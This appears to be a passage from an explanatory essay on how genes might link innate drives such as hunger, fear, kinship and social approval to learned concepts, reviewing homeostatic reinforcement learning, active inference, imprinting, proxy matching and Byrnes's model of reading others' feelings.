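If the estimate is wrong, the animal's behaviour no longer meets its body's needs. Animals work for saccharin, for example, because it tastes as if it contained energy, but it has none. For very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward, whatever the animal's bodily state. When D is the squared distance, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, where K is the size of the meal. With a bonus of 400 and meals of size 20, the animal would behave as if its set point were 110 instead of 100, and it would overeat indefinitely. Keramati and Gutkin introduced the bonus to describe overeating, so it doesn't explain why overeating happens.

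Value can spread from taste to whatever predicts it. Hull's theory had trouble explaining why people want money, or why an animal approaches a light that comes before food, because neither reduces a bodily need. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the fall in drive replaces the reward r in the learning rule from the juice example. Concepts that are active before meals and actions that lead to meals therefore gain value.

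Animals can also learn to correct a change in body state before it happens. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A thermostat that reacted only to the current temperature would not do this. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response because warming up at the signal reduced their total deviation from normal temperature over the day.

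A stored value can be wrong when the body's state changes. Someone who always ate noodles at an energy level of 60 might learn that noodles are worth 1,200, which would be badly wrong after a large lunch. One remedy is to learn a separate value for each combination of bodily state and situation. Another is to store what noodles do to the body and calculate the reward when it is needed. With the second method, the hungry person's world model groups the unvisited restaurant with places whose meals add about 20 to her energy level. At her present level of 60, the predicted reward for going there is 1,200. After lunch, at 95, it would be −200.

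This second method can also explain why the rats suddenly wanted salty water. They had learned to expect salt from the taste while they had plenty of it, when more would have taken them past the set point. Once they ran short, the salt they expected became rewarding. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to this appetite, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) extends it to how the brain adjusts learned values to the state of the body.

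This explains much of how hunger connects to a learned concept. The steering circuits only need an estimate of how going to the restaurant would affect the body, and the animal can learn to make such estimates because signals from the mouth and gut correct them after every meal.

The theory doesn't fully explain why a hungry person wants noodles in particular. If she expected porridge to restore every bodily quantity equally well, she should have no preference between noodles and porridge unless one also carried a bonus for taste. Keramati and Gutkin list other gaps. The set points in their model stay fixed, whereas drug tolerance may involve a set point that moves, and the model's agents know their own bodily state exactly. The theory also doesn't explain why parents sometimes sacrifice their bodies for their offspring. Most importantly, it covers only rewards that have a regulated quantity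 behind them, which leaves out novelty and other people.

### Kulveit's reply to Turner

Jan Kulveit thinks bodily regulation solves much more of the problem of connecting innate drives to learned world models than hunger alone would suggest. He leads a research group that studies systems of humans and AIs. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) interviewed him about the theory of the brain he relies on.

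Kulveit replies to Turner that genes controlled bodies and behavior long before the cortex evolved. They guided the growth of a single cell into a whole animal with its parts in the right places, and organisms without neurons could find food, avoid danger and reproduce. The circuits that achieved this must have specified, in some form, most of the states that matter for survival. When the cortex appeared, natural selection could therefore connect the new learning machinery to these old control circuits instead of having to locate food or danger inside a learned world model. Kulveit thinks it did so mainly through interoception.

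The connection works because the cortex learns by predicting its inputs, which include signals from the body. To predict a rush of fear, a child's cortex has to learn what tends to come before one. Its concept of a dangerous animal then forms partly as a way of predicting the body's response to such animals. On this account, the concept is connected to fear from the start, so nothing has to find it in the finished world model and attach it to fear later.

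Kulveit notes that just imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon makes your body begin to respond. He describes a loop in which a high-level interpretation, such as seeing a lion, triggers older circuits that release chemicals into the body. The cortex then senses the change and takes it into account.

Turner's engineer had no comparable signal, because nothing in the machine varied with the presence of trees. An animal's genes provide dozens of signals at known locations, and any concept that helps predict a signal will carry information about it.

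Turner agreed that the control circuits came first and said his essay should have discussed them. But he asked whether anyone knows that evolution connected the cortex to them in the way Kulveit describes. He expected some of this to happen, but he asked for evidence that it gave genes meaningful access to abstract concepts, because he knew of none.

The example of the armed stranger shows that a thought can set off a bodily response, but this isn't evidence for Kulveit's version in particular, because every theory in this debate has to allow for it. Under shard theory, for example, past rewards and punishments could have made the thought of the stranger frightening. To support Kulveit's version, researchers would need to show that concepts form partly by predicting bodily signals, and that they form differently when those signals are missing.

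Some of the disagreement is also about words. In Kulveit's account, genes specify a bodily signal and learning connects it to the world. Turner could accept this as an indirect method, while Kulveit is unsure whether to call it direct or indirect. Richard Ngo similarly told Turner and his colleague Pope that people might differ on whether to call a method roundabout or direct.

They disagree more about how widely the method applies. Kulveit thinks it lets genes point fairly easily to sex and to love for one's family. Sexual arousal at least has distinctive effects on the body. Another participant in the discussion accepted the general idea but couldn't see how bodily signals would make love for one's family any easier to specify. Prediction connects a concept to a signal only if the signal already occurs at the right times. Low energy produces its signal without help from the cortex, but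 if love for a brother has a signal of its own, something must first produce that signal in the brother's presence and not in a stranger's.

### Fixed priors and reward

Kulveit describes drives in terms of active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, perception and action both reduce the difference between what an organism predicts and what it senses. If you expect your cup to be full and find it empty, you can change your belief or fill the cup. Kulveit's earlier essay *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* offers a similar account of human motivation as a best guess.

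A fixed prior is a prediction that evidence cannot change. Genes might, for example, fix the prediction that you are not hungry. When signals from your body contradict it, you can resolve the conflict only by eating, which makes the prediction true. To find food, you use your learned world model, which includes what you know about fridges, shops and restaurants. Kulveit says each fixed prior, together with the circuits that grow up around it, behaves rather like a smaller agent inside the person. Yoshida and colleagues mention simulations that suggest an advantage for a similar design, in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete to choose the next action.

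Keramati and Gutkin show how closely this resembles their own theory. Active inference measures how unexpected a state is by its surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. Let p(H) be the probability of finding a member of the species in bodily state H once evolution has settled down. If

p(H) ∝ e^(−D(H)), then −ln p(H) = D(H) + a constant.

Surprise and drive then rise and fall together. In the example with a set point of 100, an energy level of 60 is both uncomfortable and very improbable for this species.

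The theories differ in how they link this quantity to behaviour. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, one circuit calculates a reward from the fall in drive and another system learns from it. Without that reward, the animal would learn nothing about what to seek. Active inference has no separate reward. The animal's wants are part of its predictions, and it chooses actions that it expects to make those predictions true.

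It may be hard to tell active inference from reinforcement learning by watching an animal. *free energy principle*, a LessWrong entry, reports that active inference is formally equivalent to one version of reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats choosing an action as an inference problem. Some supporters still consider active inference a more principled rival. Given the equivalence, whether the brain uses fixed priors or rewards is mainly a question about its mechanism, and either could link hunger to a learned concept.

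Another critic of Kulveit's model doubts that a fixed prior is really a prediction. In the past, many animals got far less sex or sugar than would have satisfied them. An accurate prediction would have been that this would continue, and an animal that acted only to fulfil such predictions would not have sought more. Selection favoured a much higher set point because animals that aimed for it left more offspring. This is a good objection to inferring set points from what usually happened to an animal's ancestors. The mechanism could still work, since a useful but inaccurate prediction could drive behaviour, but "fixed prior" would then be largely another name for a goal.

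### The dark room

According to active inference, organisms try to avoid surprise. The dark-room objection is that they might then be expected to find a dark, silent room and stay there, since hardly anything unexpected would happen, but real animals don't behave this way.

The usual answer is that surprise depends on what the organism predicts about its own body as well as its surroundings. Even in a perfectly predictable room, the animal's energy level will fall from 100 to 90 and then to 60. Under the equation above, its surprise will rise to 100 and then 1,600 above its minimum. The animal can't get used to starving, because its prediction that it is well fed is fixed, so it has to leave the room.

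This answer works for hunger, thirst and cold. It is less convincing for an animal whose needs are met, because it would have no bodily reason to leave a well-stocked dark room. Children with full stomachs still want to go out and play. A fixed prior favouring varied surroundings would solve the problem, but genes would have to supply that too, and it would have to refer to something other than the body's state. Keramati and Gutkin's theory has the same gap because it leaves out the rewards of novelty.

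### Whether acceptance can have a set point

If loneliness resembles hunger, social contact might also have a set point, a possibility Yoshida and colleagues take seriously. They cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that identified circuits in the hypothalamus that seem to regulate social contact somewhat as other circuits regulate eating. They also mention a proposal that the financial goals people set for themselves work like set points, although no organ senses how much money a person has.

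To treat acceptance the same way, we have to specify what quantity the drive keeps in balance and how the brain measures it. Two simulations from 2025 make different assumptions about these.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) made one agent's drive depend partly on another's bodily state. In their simplest environment, a Possessor has food and a Partner does not. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at every step. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the Partner's. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

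The Possessor's own drive is the surprise of its state, with a desired probability of 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. This gives a drive of about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 training runs of each. The Possessor could have an ordinary drive, it could also observe the Partner's energy, it could have a coupled drive, or it could have both the observation and the coupling. The coupled drive was

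D = D_Possessor + 0.5 × D_Partner.

When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing the food gives the Possessor a one-in-ten risk of becoming hungry, an average loss of about 0.29. Without the coupling it gets nothing in return, so it should eat. With the coupling, it also gains half of the Partner's relief, about 1.47, so it should pass the food. As expected, the trained agents shared food reliably only when their drives were coupled. Seeing that the Partner was hungry made no difference by itself, but agents with both the coupling and the observation passed food more selectively, when the Partner needed it.

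This result follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because the uncoupled Possessor gained nothing from keeping the Partner alive. The last environment is more informative. In it, both agents could move around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each might therefore have benefited from a habit of mutual help, but helping still didn't emerge without the coupling.

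Yoshida and Man also tested whether an agent could work out the other's energy from its expression. The same fixed network in both agents turned energy into an expression of five numbers. The Possessor learned to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the Partner. When the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions, both agents survived for the following average numbers of steps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

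| How the Possessor used the Partner's estimated energy | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| As information only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Through a coupled drive only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the Partners in the first row probably got almost no food. Learning to read expressions helped the coupled agents, but even those that hadn't learned did much better than the uncoupled ones. Yoshida and Man say this result needs further study.

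The simulation usefully models how an innate drive might come to depend on a learned estimate of somebody else's condition. The agent learns the estimate using its own body's states as the correct answers, so its genes don't have to specify where the estimate is in its world model. However, an animal can't usually see its own face, so it couldn't learn to read other faces in quite this way. Yoshida and Man also built in the coupling and chose its strength. The resulting agent wants its partner to be well fed, which is different from wanting its partner's good opinion.

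Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, gave each of six simulated animals a social need as well as a need for food. Each animal had to keep its Energy near a set point of 0.7 and its Socialness near a set point of 0.8, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Eating restored Energy, and touching another animal restored Socialness. An animal chose between them by comparing the two deficits, each multiplied by a factor that rose with the availability of food or company. For example, an animal with both levels at 0.5 would have an Energy deficit of 0.2 and a Socialness deficit of 0.3, so it would look for company unless food was considerably easier to find.

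Khan compared agents with three kinds of regulation. The first had fixed set points. The second had a stress signal, modelled on the hormone cortisol, that lowered the Energy set point when conditions got worse. The third also had a signal modelled on oxytocin, which rose with friendly contact and usually made the agents harder to stress. Khan tested each kind in worlds where the food supply was constant, changed gradually or changed abruptly, with 24 runs of up to 30,000 steps for every combination. On average, agents with the stress signal lived about 13 per cent longer than those with fixed set points, and agents with both signals lived about 29 per cent longer.

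These results support flexible set points, at least in a simulation where adjusting them carries no penalty, a limitation that Khan acknowledges. They are much weaker evidence about acceptance, because Socialness tracks touch, and both grooming and attacking count as touch and restore it. The amount restored also rises with stress, and only stressed agents attack. An agent that attacks a weaker neighbour can therefore restore more Socialness than a calm agent with the same deficit does by grooming a friend.

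A touch counter would register nothing when Rita makes her remark, because she is still sitting across the table and you have as much company as you had a minute earlier. A better counter could distinguish friendly from hostile contact, perhaps by tone of voice or facial expression, but Rita's tone may have been pleasant, and only your estimate of her opinion has changed.

Kulveit's method could still apply if being slighted reliably produced a bodily response, such as a flush or a tightening in the stomach. The cortex would learn to predict the response, and its concept of a slight would form partly around it. For hunger, the body supplies the teaching signal, since energy falls whether or not anyone understands it. But a flush at an insult happens only after something in the brain has detected the insult, so an innate circuit would have to produce the teaching signal for acceptance from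 cues available before the child has any idea what respect is.

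## Simple innate detectors that train learned ones

Genes can build a crude detector that responds to anything large, close and moving, but they can't specify where an animal's concept of its mother will form. Byrnes and Cannell both think the crude detector could train a second circuit to recognise the mother. The second circuit can take inputs from all over the cortex, because learning determines which ones matter. Genes specify the connection that carries its output, so a drive can use that output without searching the world model.

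In Byrnes's theory, the second circuit is a learned predictor of one innate signal, such as the signal for crying, goosebumps or running from a predator. According to the Asterisk essay, a great many cortical neurons feed into the predictor at first. During training, connections from neurons that help it predict the signal survive, and the others weaken. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these predictors, mostly in and around the striatum.

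This could explain why someone is frightened to hear there is a snake in her sleeping bag. Suppose that an innate detector frightened her as a child whenever it responded to a snake's shape or movement. A predictor of that fear would have learned to respond to whatever was active in her cortex at those moments, including her concept of a snake. Now the word "snake" activates that concept, and the predictor signals the steering circuits even though the innate detector has no shape or movement to respond to.

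### How a gosling could learn its mother

In filial imprinting, goslings follow a conspicuous object that they saw between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The object is nearly always their mother, but it can be a box or a boot. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes uses imprinting as an exercise in explaining how a drive could connect to a learned concept. He considers his model plausible but says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether it is correct.

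The teacher in his model is the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus. During the critical period, it checks the scene for anything roughly like a mother. When it finds something, it sends a correction to a "mommy" predictor, which adjusts its connections so that the same pattern of cortical activity produces a higher output next time.

The learning rule from the juice example can represent this training. Let y be the predictor's output when the gosling sees its mother, and let t be the teaching signal, which is 1 when the detector responds and 0 when it doesn't. Each sighting changes the output by

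Δy = α(t − y),

where α is the learning rate. If y starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the output is 0.5 after the first sighting, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. The grass behind the mother is in view too, but it is also there when the detector is silent, so it should lose its influence in the same way that the juice pouch did.

After the critical period, α falls to 0, so the output for the mother stays at 0.875 permanently. If α had stayed at 0.5, the output for a dog that walked past and set off the detector would rise to 0.5 after one look. The output for the mother would fall to about 0.44 the first time she sat too still to set off the detector.

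The predictor's output can then reward being near the mother and looking at her. If a gosling loses sight of her and considers going round a bush to find her, the thought of her also activates the predictor, which makes the plan attractive. The optic tectum couldn't do this by itself, because it responds only to what is in front of the eyes.

Three hours is a short time to learn what the mother looks like, and one reader of Byrnes's model suggested that the predictor should go on to learn her voice and smell. Byrnes replied that it would no longer have an independent training signal. If it trained on its own confident judgments, it might keep recognizing the mother as her appearance changed, or it might gradually start responding to meaningless patterns. He suggested that an older goose might instead rely on another mechanism, such as a liking for geese it knows well.

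### Fear of strangers

Byrnes's second example has no critical period. Many small children are happy with adults they know but frightened of strangers, especially when a stranger comes close or picks them up. He proposes that the brainstem has an innate detector for adult humans, based on sight, sound and smell, which triggers fear by default. But if the learned predictors forecast safety and affection, the steering circuit uses that forecast instead.

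When a child first sees a particular stranger, the detector responds and the predictors make no specific prediction, so the child is frightened. That fear corrects the predictors, which predict fear the next time. Then the stranger stays for a while and brings out a toy. Other brainstem circuits detect that nothing bad has happened, and other predictors respond to the toy as a sign that it is playtime. The child relaxes, and this corrects the predictors again. By the third visit they predict a pleasant time, and the detector no longer causes fear.

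With the same learning rate of 0.5, two frightening moments would raise the predicted fear from 0 to 0.75, and two relaxed ones would then reduce it to about 0.19. The genes supply only a detector for adults, but the child learns a different reaction to each adult it knows.

In this design, unlike in the imprinting model, an expectation of fear could produce fear and then seem to be confirmed, because the predictors influence the signal that trains them. The child recovers only because other circuits track whether anything bad has actually happened.

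Byrnes offers this as a simplified sketch and isn't sure that it happens in people. A reader proposed an explanation that needs no innate detector for adults. On this view, children soon learn how cups and balls move, but people remain hard to predict. A child may go on expecting both good and bad things from a stranger, and this makes the child wary.

### Proxy matching

Cannell calls this general method proxy matching. A simple innate circuit, the proxy, is active at roughly the same times as a learned circuit during an early stage of development. The brain uses that correlation to identify the learned circuit, which then gradually replaces the proxy. The proxy can be far cruder than the concept it identifies, because it only has to distinguish that concept from the others the young animal might have learned by then.

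He thinks sexual attraction develops out of something like imprinting. Simple face detectors and other innate circuits first pick out the human form, and later circuits respond to symmetry, body shape and the physical changes of puberty. This would explain why pictures can arouse people, since a picture contains many of the features these circuits respond to.

For fear, Cannell suggests innate detectors for loud noises, large, fast-moving objects and steep drops. These can protect a young animal long before it understands what might kill it. He doesn't think the fear of death needs a proxy, because anyone who can plan will see that death would prevent everything else they want to do.

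In his account, jealousy takes two steps. Attraction first fixes a person's attention on somebody. Other innate circuits respond to signs of interest between people, such as gaze, smiles, laughter, touch, tone of voice and widened pupils. Together these could pick out the learned concept "the person I want is attracted to someone else". As evidence, he says that people get angry at objects more readily than they get jealous of them, which he would expect if jealousy depended on more cues. This is suggestive, but the same difference would appear if jealousy simply required a belief about another person's feelings.

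Cannell wondered how a learner could become better than a crude teacher that makes mistakes. In his example, a program learns to recognise cats from pictures labelled by a poor cat detector. One in five of the pictures shows a cat. If the detector responds to 80 per cent of the cats and 10 per cent of everything else, then out of 1,000 pictures it will correctly label 160 as cats and wrongly label 80 others, so a third of the pictures labelled "cat" will show something else. If those mistakes are a random assortment, cats will still be the best simple explanation of the labels, but if they are all small dogs, the program may learn a concept that includes small dogs.

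Cannell's remedy is to combine the detector's labels with what the cortex has already learned about how things look. The learned circuit would respond only to things that the detector would probably label as cats and that closely resemble the circuit's training examples. It could then reject a stuffed toy that the detector would mistake for a cat.

Cannell also asked why the detector and the learned circuit couldn't both be in the amygdala, a group of structures deep in the brain that helps produce emotional reactions. Byrnes answered that visual signals reach the amygdala only after passing through at least one stage of partly random wiring. An innate detector can't cope with this because the genes have to specify in advance what each of its inputs means, whereas a learned circuit can learn which inputs are useful. The superior colliculus is more suitable, and Byrnes notes that it seems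 related to a circuit that makes simpler animals swim away from a shadow.

### A proxy for being cheated

Turner was not convinced that imprinting bears on his argument, because a gosling's detector relies on direct sensory cues, and he had already agreed that genes can connect a circuit to the senses. He thought the difficulty was with abstract concepts, such as the idea that somebody is cheating you, and asked what proxy could reliably go with that idea. His own candidates, such as a circuit that detects the bodily signs of anger, seemed implausible to him.

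In the imprinting model, the trained predictor responds to the thought of the mother as well as to the sight of her, so the drive does end up connected to a learned concept, even though every step starts from the senses. The method could extend to cheating only if some early cue occurs more often with cheating than with the situations most similar to it.

Small children often have things snatched from them. A circuit could respond when a toy moves from the child's hand to someone else's and the child becomes distressed. It might train a predictor that responds to "he took what was mine". However, a swindle can look and feel exactly like a fair trade until the victim discovers the loss, sometimes weeks later. To detect a swindle, the circuit would need input from a learned idea of what each side had agreed to, and nobody in this debate has explained where that input would come from.

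Another participant thought genes could pick out abstract concepts by example. To find the concept of a tree, they could encode rough versions of a few trees and select the neuron in the mature brain that responded to them most strongly. For death, the examples might be what follows a severe illness, what resembles dreamless sleep and what leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner replied that genes would have just as much trouble picking out many of the concepts in these examples. His colleague Pope objected that ideas of death differ too much between cultures, and that children often have to be told that death isn't just a long sleep. The proposal shows that a loose definition can work, but examples help only if an innate circuit can recognise them.

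### Labels and rewards

Imprinting has two possible interpretations. The detector may label a concept, so that the gosling's brain marks a certain pattern as "mother" and uses that label whenever it makes a decision. Or the detector may only supply reward, so that the gosling forms a habit of following whatever was in front of it when the reward came. Byrnes's model uses a label, while Turner and Pope's shard theory relies on reward.

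A habit and a frozen label should lead to different behavior once the detector stops responding. If the gosling had only a habit, following would no longer be rewarded, and the value of the mother would fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 at a learning rate of 0.5. With a frozen label, the predictor itself would keep supplying the reward, and the gosling would keep following. A drive could also use the label for a new purpose straight away. For example, an alarm circuit could make the gosling call whenever the label was absent, even if the gosling had never been rewarded for calling.

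The evidence may be hard to interpret, because a mother provides warmth and safety, which could maintain a habit after the detector stopped responding. The reader who distinguished the two interpretations expects both to be true. He suggests that habits may have more influence on which actions come to mind, and labels on which of those actions an animal chooses.

### Learning hands and gaze from motion

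Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, showed that a crude detector can train a much better one on ordinary video. Babies learn to recognise hands in their first months, although hands are small, change shape constantly and don't stand out from their surroundings. Standard object-finding programs didn't discover hands on their own, even when trained on a lot of video.

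Ullman's team gave their program an innate cue, the "mover" event, in which a moving patch of the image touches a stationary patch and makes it move or change. Detecting these events required no concept of an object. The program divided each frame into squares of 30 by 30 pixels and searched for squares that motion entered, stayed in briefly and then left, and that looked different afterwards.

They used 30 videos, about 65 minutes in total, of people walking around and handling things. About 65 per cent of the patches that the program marked as movers contained hands. Three other methods picked out eye-catching regions, likely objects or features typical of people. For each of these methods, fewer than 2 per cent of 2,500 patches contained hands. Images of a person's own hands were also less useful for training.

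The first hand detector trained on movers was right 97 per cent of the time when it detected a hand, but it found only 2 per cent of the hands in the videos, mainly those that were grasping. The program then improved the detector by following each detected hand for up to two seconds to collect new views of it, and by learning where hands tend to be in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. It could then learn new hand shapes from hands in familiar positions, and new positions from hands with familiar shapes. After three rounds, the detector was nearly as good as one trained on hands that people had labelled.

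The program used the same cue to learn where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so at the start of each mover event the program stored an image of the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. To judge a new face, it found the ten most similar stored faces and took a weighted average of their directions. The researchers trained it on videos of seven people and tested it on an eighth, rotating through all eight. On 807 images, its accuracy approached that of two human observers. The researchers had removed images in which the program found no face or both observers were wrong by more than 30 degrees, so the test left out some of the hardest cases.

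About a third of the mover patches contained no hand, but the program still learned to recognize hands, which partly addresses Cannell's worry about bad labels. The result also shows that one crude cue can support a chain of concepts. A child who can follow another person's gaze can learn what that person is attending to, which the Asterisk essay describes as a step towards imitation and an understanding of other minds. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) extends the approach by comparing pairs of similar networks that learn to predict events in moving scenes. Networks that first learned simpler concepts, such as whether something is alive or has a goal, had an advantage.

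The program shows that this kind of learning is possible, but not that babies do it. Ullman and colleagues gave it a ready-made face detector for learning gaze direction, and they leave open whether babies are born sensitive to movers or become so very early. They propose a test in which young monkeys repeatedly see an artificial device moving objects. If the theory is right, brain regions that normally respond to hands may come to respond to the device. Even then, the monkeys would have learned only a concept, and something would still have to connect it to a drive.

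### Who counts as a sibling

With kinship, the learned concept does affect motives. In 1891, Edward Westermarck proposed that people who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other. The Westermarck effect, as it is now called, would protect people from incest even if they knew nothing about genetics.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the brain keeps a kinship index for each familiar person, an estimate of how closely related that person is to oneself. A high index increases both willingness to help that person and aversion to sex with them. They argue that the cues that set the index must be innate, because nobody could learn which cues correlate with relatedness without already knowing who their relatives were.

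They tested two cues that children could use to recognize siblings. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is her sibling. A younger child can't have seen her mother caring for an older sibling as a newborn, so she has to rely on how long they have lived together.

More than 600 people, mostly of student age, answered questions about their families. To measure altruism, the researchers added the number of favours each person had done for a sibling in the past month to their willingness, from 0 to 6, to donate a kidney. They measured aversion to incest by asking people how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, and how wrong they thought incest was between a brother and sister they didn't know. The table shows how strongly each response correlated with the number of years the siblings had lived together before the person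 turned 18.

| Response | Number of cases | Correlation without the maternal cue | Correlation with the maternal cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 287 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 74 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, rated by men | 246 | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 243 | 0.33 | −0.10 |

Years of living together predicted altruism only among people who lacked the maternal cue. People with the cue were highly altruistic toward their siblings however long they had shared a home, while people without it reached the same level only after about 14 to 18 years together. Among older siblings, the maternal cue predicted altruism after controlling for years together (a correlation of 0.22), but years together predicted almost nothing after controlling for the maternal cue (0.04). Time together also predicted most responses better than people's beliefs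 about whether they were related, including among step-siblings and adopted siblings.

Helping and sexual aversion follow the same pattern, which is striking because a general liking for people one grew up with would explain the helping but not obviously the aversion. However, the study relies on correlations and self-reports, and a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in altruism. The researchers also inferred, rather than observed, that a person had seen their mother with a baby. They made this inference when the person had lived with a sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother.

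Later findings are mixed. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* reports that living together influences sibling relationships more than genetic relatedness does. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* finds that years spent with a sibling of the same sex affected disgust and moral judgment, while years with a sibling of the other sex did not. Lieberman and colleagues had found the reverse for moral judgment, though both comparisons used small samples. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* shows that people in a large survey objected more to incest when it would do more genetic harm, but the data don't show how much of this is due to cultural norms.

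Researchers also disagree about whether there is a critical period. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* re-examines a claim that the first six years are decisive, which was based on only 14 marriages within children's groups on Israeli kibbutzim. In eight, the couple had joined the same group after the age of six, but in 12 they had been together only after the age of three, so the data support a limit of three years equally well. Studies of Taiwanese marriages in which the bride had grown up in her future husband's family also suggested the first three years. Lieberman and colleagues instead found that total time together predicted people's responses better than the age at which it began.

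Byrnes has suggested that the Westermarck effect might work like his model of imprinting. If so, Lieberman's results imply that the predictor learns much more slowly and doesn't stop after a few hours. With a learning rate of 0.15 a year, for example, a predictor that started at 0 would reach 0.9 after 14 years. Cannell proposes a different proxy for kinship, the amount of cortex that a person devotes to modelling somebody. That amount would grow with familiarity, but the proposal doesn't explain why years together stop mattering when the maternal cue is present.

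The maternal cue is also more complex than the one a gosling detects. A child can notice that her own mother is caring for a newborn only after learning to recognise her mother. An innate circuit that responds to this cue therefore probably depends on an earlier learned predictor, just as Ullman's program needed to find faces before it could learn to detect gaze. This suggests how genes could influence reactions to something as abstract as kinship, provided each stage of learning produces a reliable signal for the next.

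## How other people's approval could become rewarding

A gosling can learn to recognise its mother because an innate detector corrects its guesses. Recognising another person's contempt is harder to learn this way, since no innate detector can detect what that person thinks of you. Byrnes proposes that people first learn to recognise feelings in themselves, where their own bodies supply the corrections, and then use what they have learned to recognise those feelings in others. He posted the idea in 2024 and revised it in May 2026 as a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

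### Learning about feelings from your own body

The hypothesis begins with innate detectors for conspecifics (members of the same species). In people, they respond to things like faces, voices and the way humans walk. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have such detectors, because nearly all animals treat their own kind differently when they mate, fight, huddle or care for young. He thinks the detectors trigger a "social attention reflex", which turns your attention to whoever set it off. A learned predictor can also trigger the reflex, so it can occur when you are only thinking about someone. He guesses that the cells that control it are in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals brain circuits behind why we help others* links that area to parenting and to comforting other adults, so it is a reasonable place to look for these cells.

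The brainstem can also influence what a predictor learns by controlling attention. Suppose you are daydreaming about a singer when a spider runs across the floor. A predictor that learned from whatever was in your mind would connect your fear to the singer. Byrnes thinks that a reflex forces your attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while you are attending to what you see. A reader objected that fear should then spread to anything you notice along with the spider, such as an exercise bike it lands on. Byrnes accepts this, but thinks that one bad experience leaves a connection too weak to notice, and that later encounters with harmless exercise bikes erase it.

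To read other people's feelings, the brain needs a predictor that learns only while you are attending to your own body. Your cortex has learned concepts for states such as stress and pleasure, but a steering circuit can't identify which pattern of activity stands for which state. The predictor takes these feeling concepts as inputs and learns which of them go with a particular innate signal, such as arousal, a state of alertness with a fast pulse. Byrnes calls this kind of predictor an "interoceptive concept finder" and compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool that researchers train to find a concept inside an artificial neural network. The predictor's output gives a fixed circuit access to a learned concept, even though it seems trivial to learn that feeling worked up goes with being worked up.

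The predictor has to stop learning when you think about other people's feelings. Suppose its output for the concept of anger is 0.8, and you are reading a novel whose hero is furious. The concept is active but your body is calm, so the teaching signal is 0. At a learning rate of 0.5, the output would fall to 0.4, then 0.2, and a few pages would disconnect the concept from the signal. If the learning rate is 0 while you read, the output stays at 0.8.

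When you notice another person, the social attention reflex briefly draws your attention away from your own body. Your concepts of feelings then no longer have to match what you feel, so they shift to fit your other thoughts, which are now about her. If she looks stressed, your concept of stress becomes active, and the predictor responds much as it would to your own stress. A gate lets this signal through only during the reflex, so the steering circuits can treat the stress as hers. The process takes a fraction of a second and requires only that you associate her with stress, not that you share it or imagine being her.

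### Telling your feelings from hers

Byrnes illustrates this with Zoe, a tyrannical boss you often find stressful to talk to. He suggests you have at least two predictors of your own arousal. One takes visual inputs and learns to expect stress when Zoe approaches. The other takes concepts of feelings as inputs and responds to how stressed she seems. The outputs in this table are invented.

| Situation | Predictor with visual inputs | Predictor with feeling concepts |
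|---|---|---|
| Zoe strolls up to your desk in a good mood | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A gentle colleague sits down, close to panic | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Both predictors learned from the same bodily signal, but they had different inputs and learned at different times. As a result, the first measures how stressful you find the encounter, and the second measures how stressed the other person seems. With only one predictor, the steering circuits could not distinguish someone who frightens you from someone who is afraid.

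The same method could explain how you read a smile. You learn that smiling goes with pleasure partly by noticing yourself smile when you are pleased. Later, somebody else's smile activates your concept of pleasure, and the predictor responds. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents similarly learned to read others' expressions from their own. Byrnes doubts that innate detectors for facial expressions are the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

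One reader doubted that "she is happy" and "I am happy" overlap enough for this to work. If they did, people could apparently make themselves feel good just by telling themselves that their friends were happy. Byrnes replied that the two thoughts share a concept, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do, but that what you know limits what you can believe. If you know that Sally is miserable, you can't just decide to think she is happy. He declined to explain why wishing to believe it doesn't activate the same concept, saying that he doesn't want to discuss the details of the brain's algorithms in public, so other researchers can't assess this gap in the argument.

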